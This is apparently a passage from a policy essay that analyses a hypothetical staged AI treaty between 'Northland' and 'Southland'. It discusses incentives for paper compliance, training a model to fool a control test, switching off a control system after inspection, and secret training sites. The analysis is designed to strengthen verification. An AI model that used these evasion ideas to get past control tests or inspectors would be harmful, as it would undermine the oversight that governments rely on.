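Suppose Southland signs the redraft but plans only to stay below X and file its reports, without working on how to control larger models. In the first year, its experts try to delay the control test, but the majority completes it. Southland passes the inspection trial in month 18 because the trial mostly requires it to open its data centres. In month 24 it has to run the control test on a real model, and it has nothing to test. Northland learns this a year before the original pact would have freed Southland's developers.

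The redraft also changes what Southland gains from paper compliance. Suppose it values models above X at 100 units, and real preparation costs 30. Under the original pact, Southland gains 100 by waiting and 70 by preparing. Under the redraft, it gains nothing by waiting and still gains 70 by preparing. Southland might instead spend 5 units on a model trained to fool the test. If this works with probability p, the expected gain is 100p − 5, which exceeds 70 only when p is above 75%. Adding a penalty of 50 for a failed attempt raises the break-even point to about 83%. A test that catches half of all fakes would therefore deter Southland even without the penalty.

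If Southland values larger models at only 20 units, it will not prepare at all and will stay under the cap permanently. Northland can accept that outcome, though it gains no partner in research on control.

Southland could still cheat in ways the redraft handles poorly. It could build a working control system, pass the test and then switch the system off in daily use, so inspectors would need to repeat the test without warning. It could also train a model at a secret site. Even if everyone acts honestly, a system that controls a model at X may fail on one at 3X.

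The redraft releases each country based on its own results, so Northland could move ahead while Southland was still failing. Southland might then leave the pact to catch up. If the pact made both countries wait until both had passed, Southland could hold Northland back by failing on purpose. Releasing each country separately seems better, but the slower country might find it easier to stay in the pact if it were offered help and the faster one waited a few months before proceeding.

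### Objections to strict staging

*Early detail may fix the wrong standard.* Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this as one half of an "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early can entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. California chose disclosure, which can inform later laws. For similar reasons, the redraft specifies who writes the test and which limit applies in the meantime, but not what the test contains. This only partly avoids the problem. Developers who have spent years building for one test will resist a better one, and the temporary cap is itself a standard based on a guess about which models are dangerous.

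*Strict terms may deter parties.* The US Congress is a current example. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, an override would need another 11 senators and up to 40 representatives. 80,000 Hours warns that winning them might require weakening the rules until they were not especially useful.

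Negotiators can keep the first limits loose and the milestones firm, since an inspection trial is far less burdensome than a low cap. 80,000 Hours thinks that mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers may already have the support of very large majorities, and both would help with later stages. A government that refuses even an undemanding test of readiness reveals something about its intentions, though it may have an honest reason, such as fear that inspectors would steal secrets. If the United States or China stayed out for that reason, the pact would do little good.

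*Automatic limits may halt useful work because of a measurement error.* A quick second test by another team would prevent most such mistakes. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the errors are independent, only 0.25% would fail both. But a second test also gives dangerous models another chance to pass. If each test misses 10% of them, 19% would pass at least one. A retest should therefore be allowed only if the first test had a specific fault, such as a broken task. MIRI's draft permits exemptions for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and lets some exempt runs exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. These exemptions protect valuable work, but they also give developers a reason to describe other models as medical.

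*One side's restraint may help a rival.* OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause could last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, they might have a couple of years before someone else caught up.

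The usual reply is to bind the rivals to the same conditions and release each side if the other breaks them. That protects a careful country only if it detects violations in time. If Northland had a six-month lead and a violation took eight months to detect, Northland would already have lost its advantage when it found out. Northland could insist on the right to act on suspicion, but then either government could leave the pact whenever it wanted by claiming to suspect the other.
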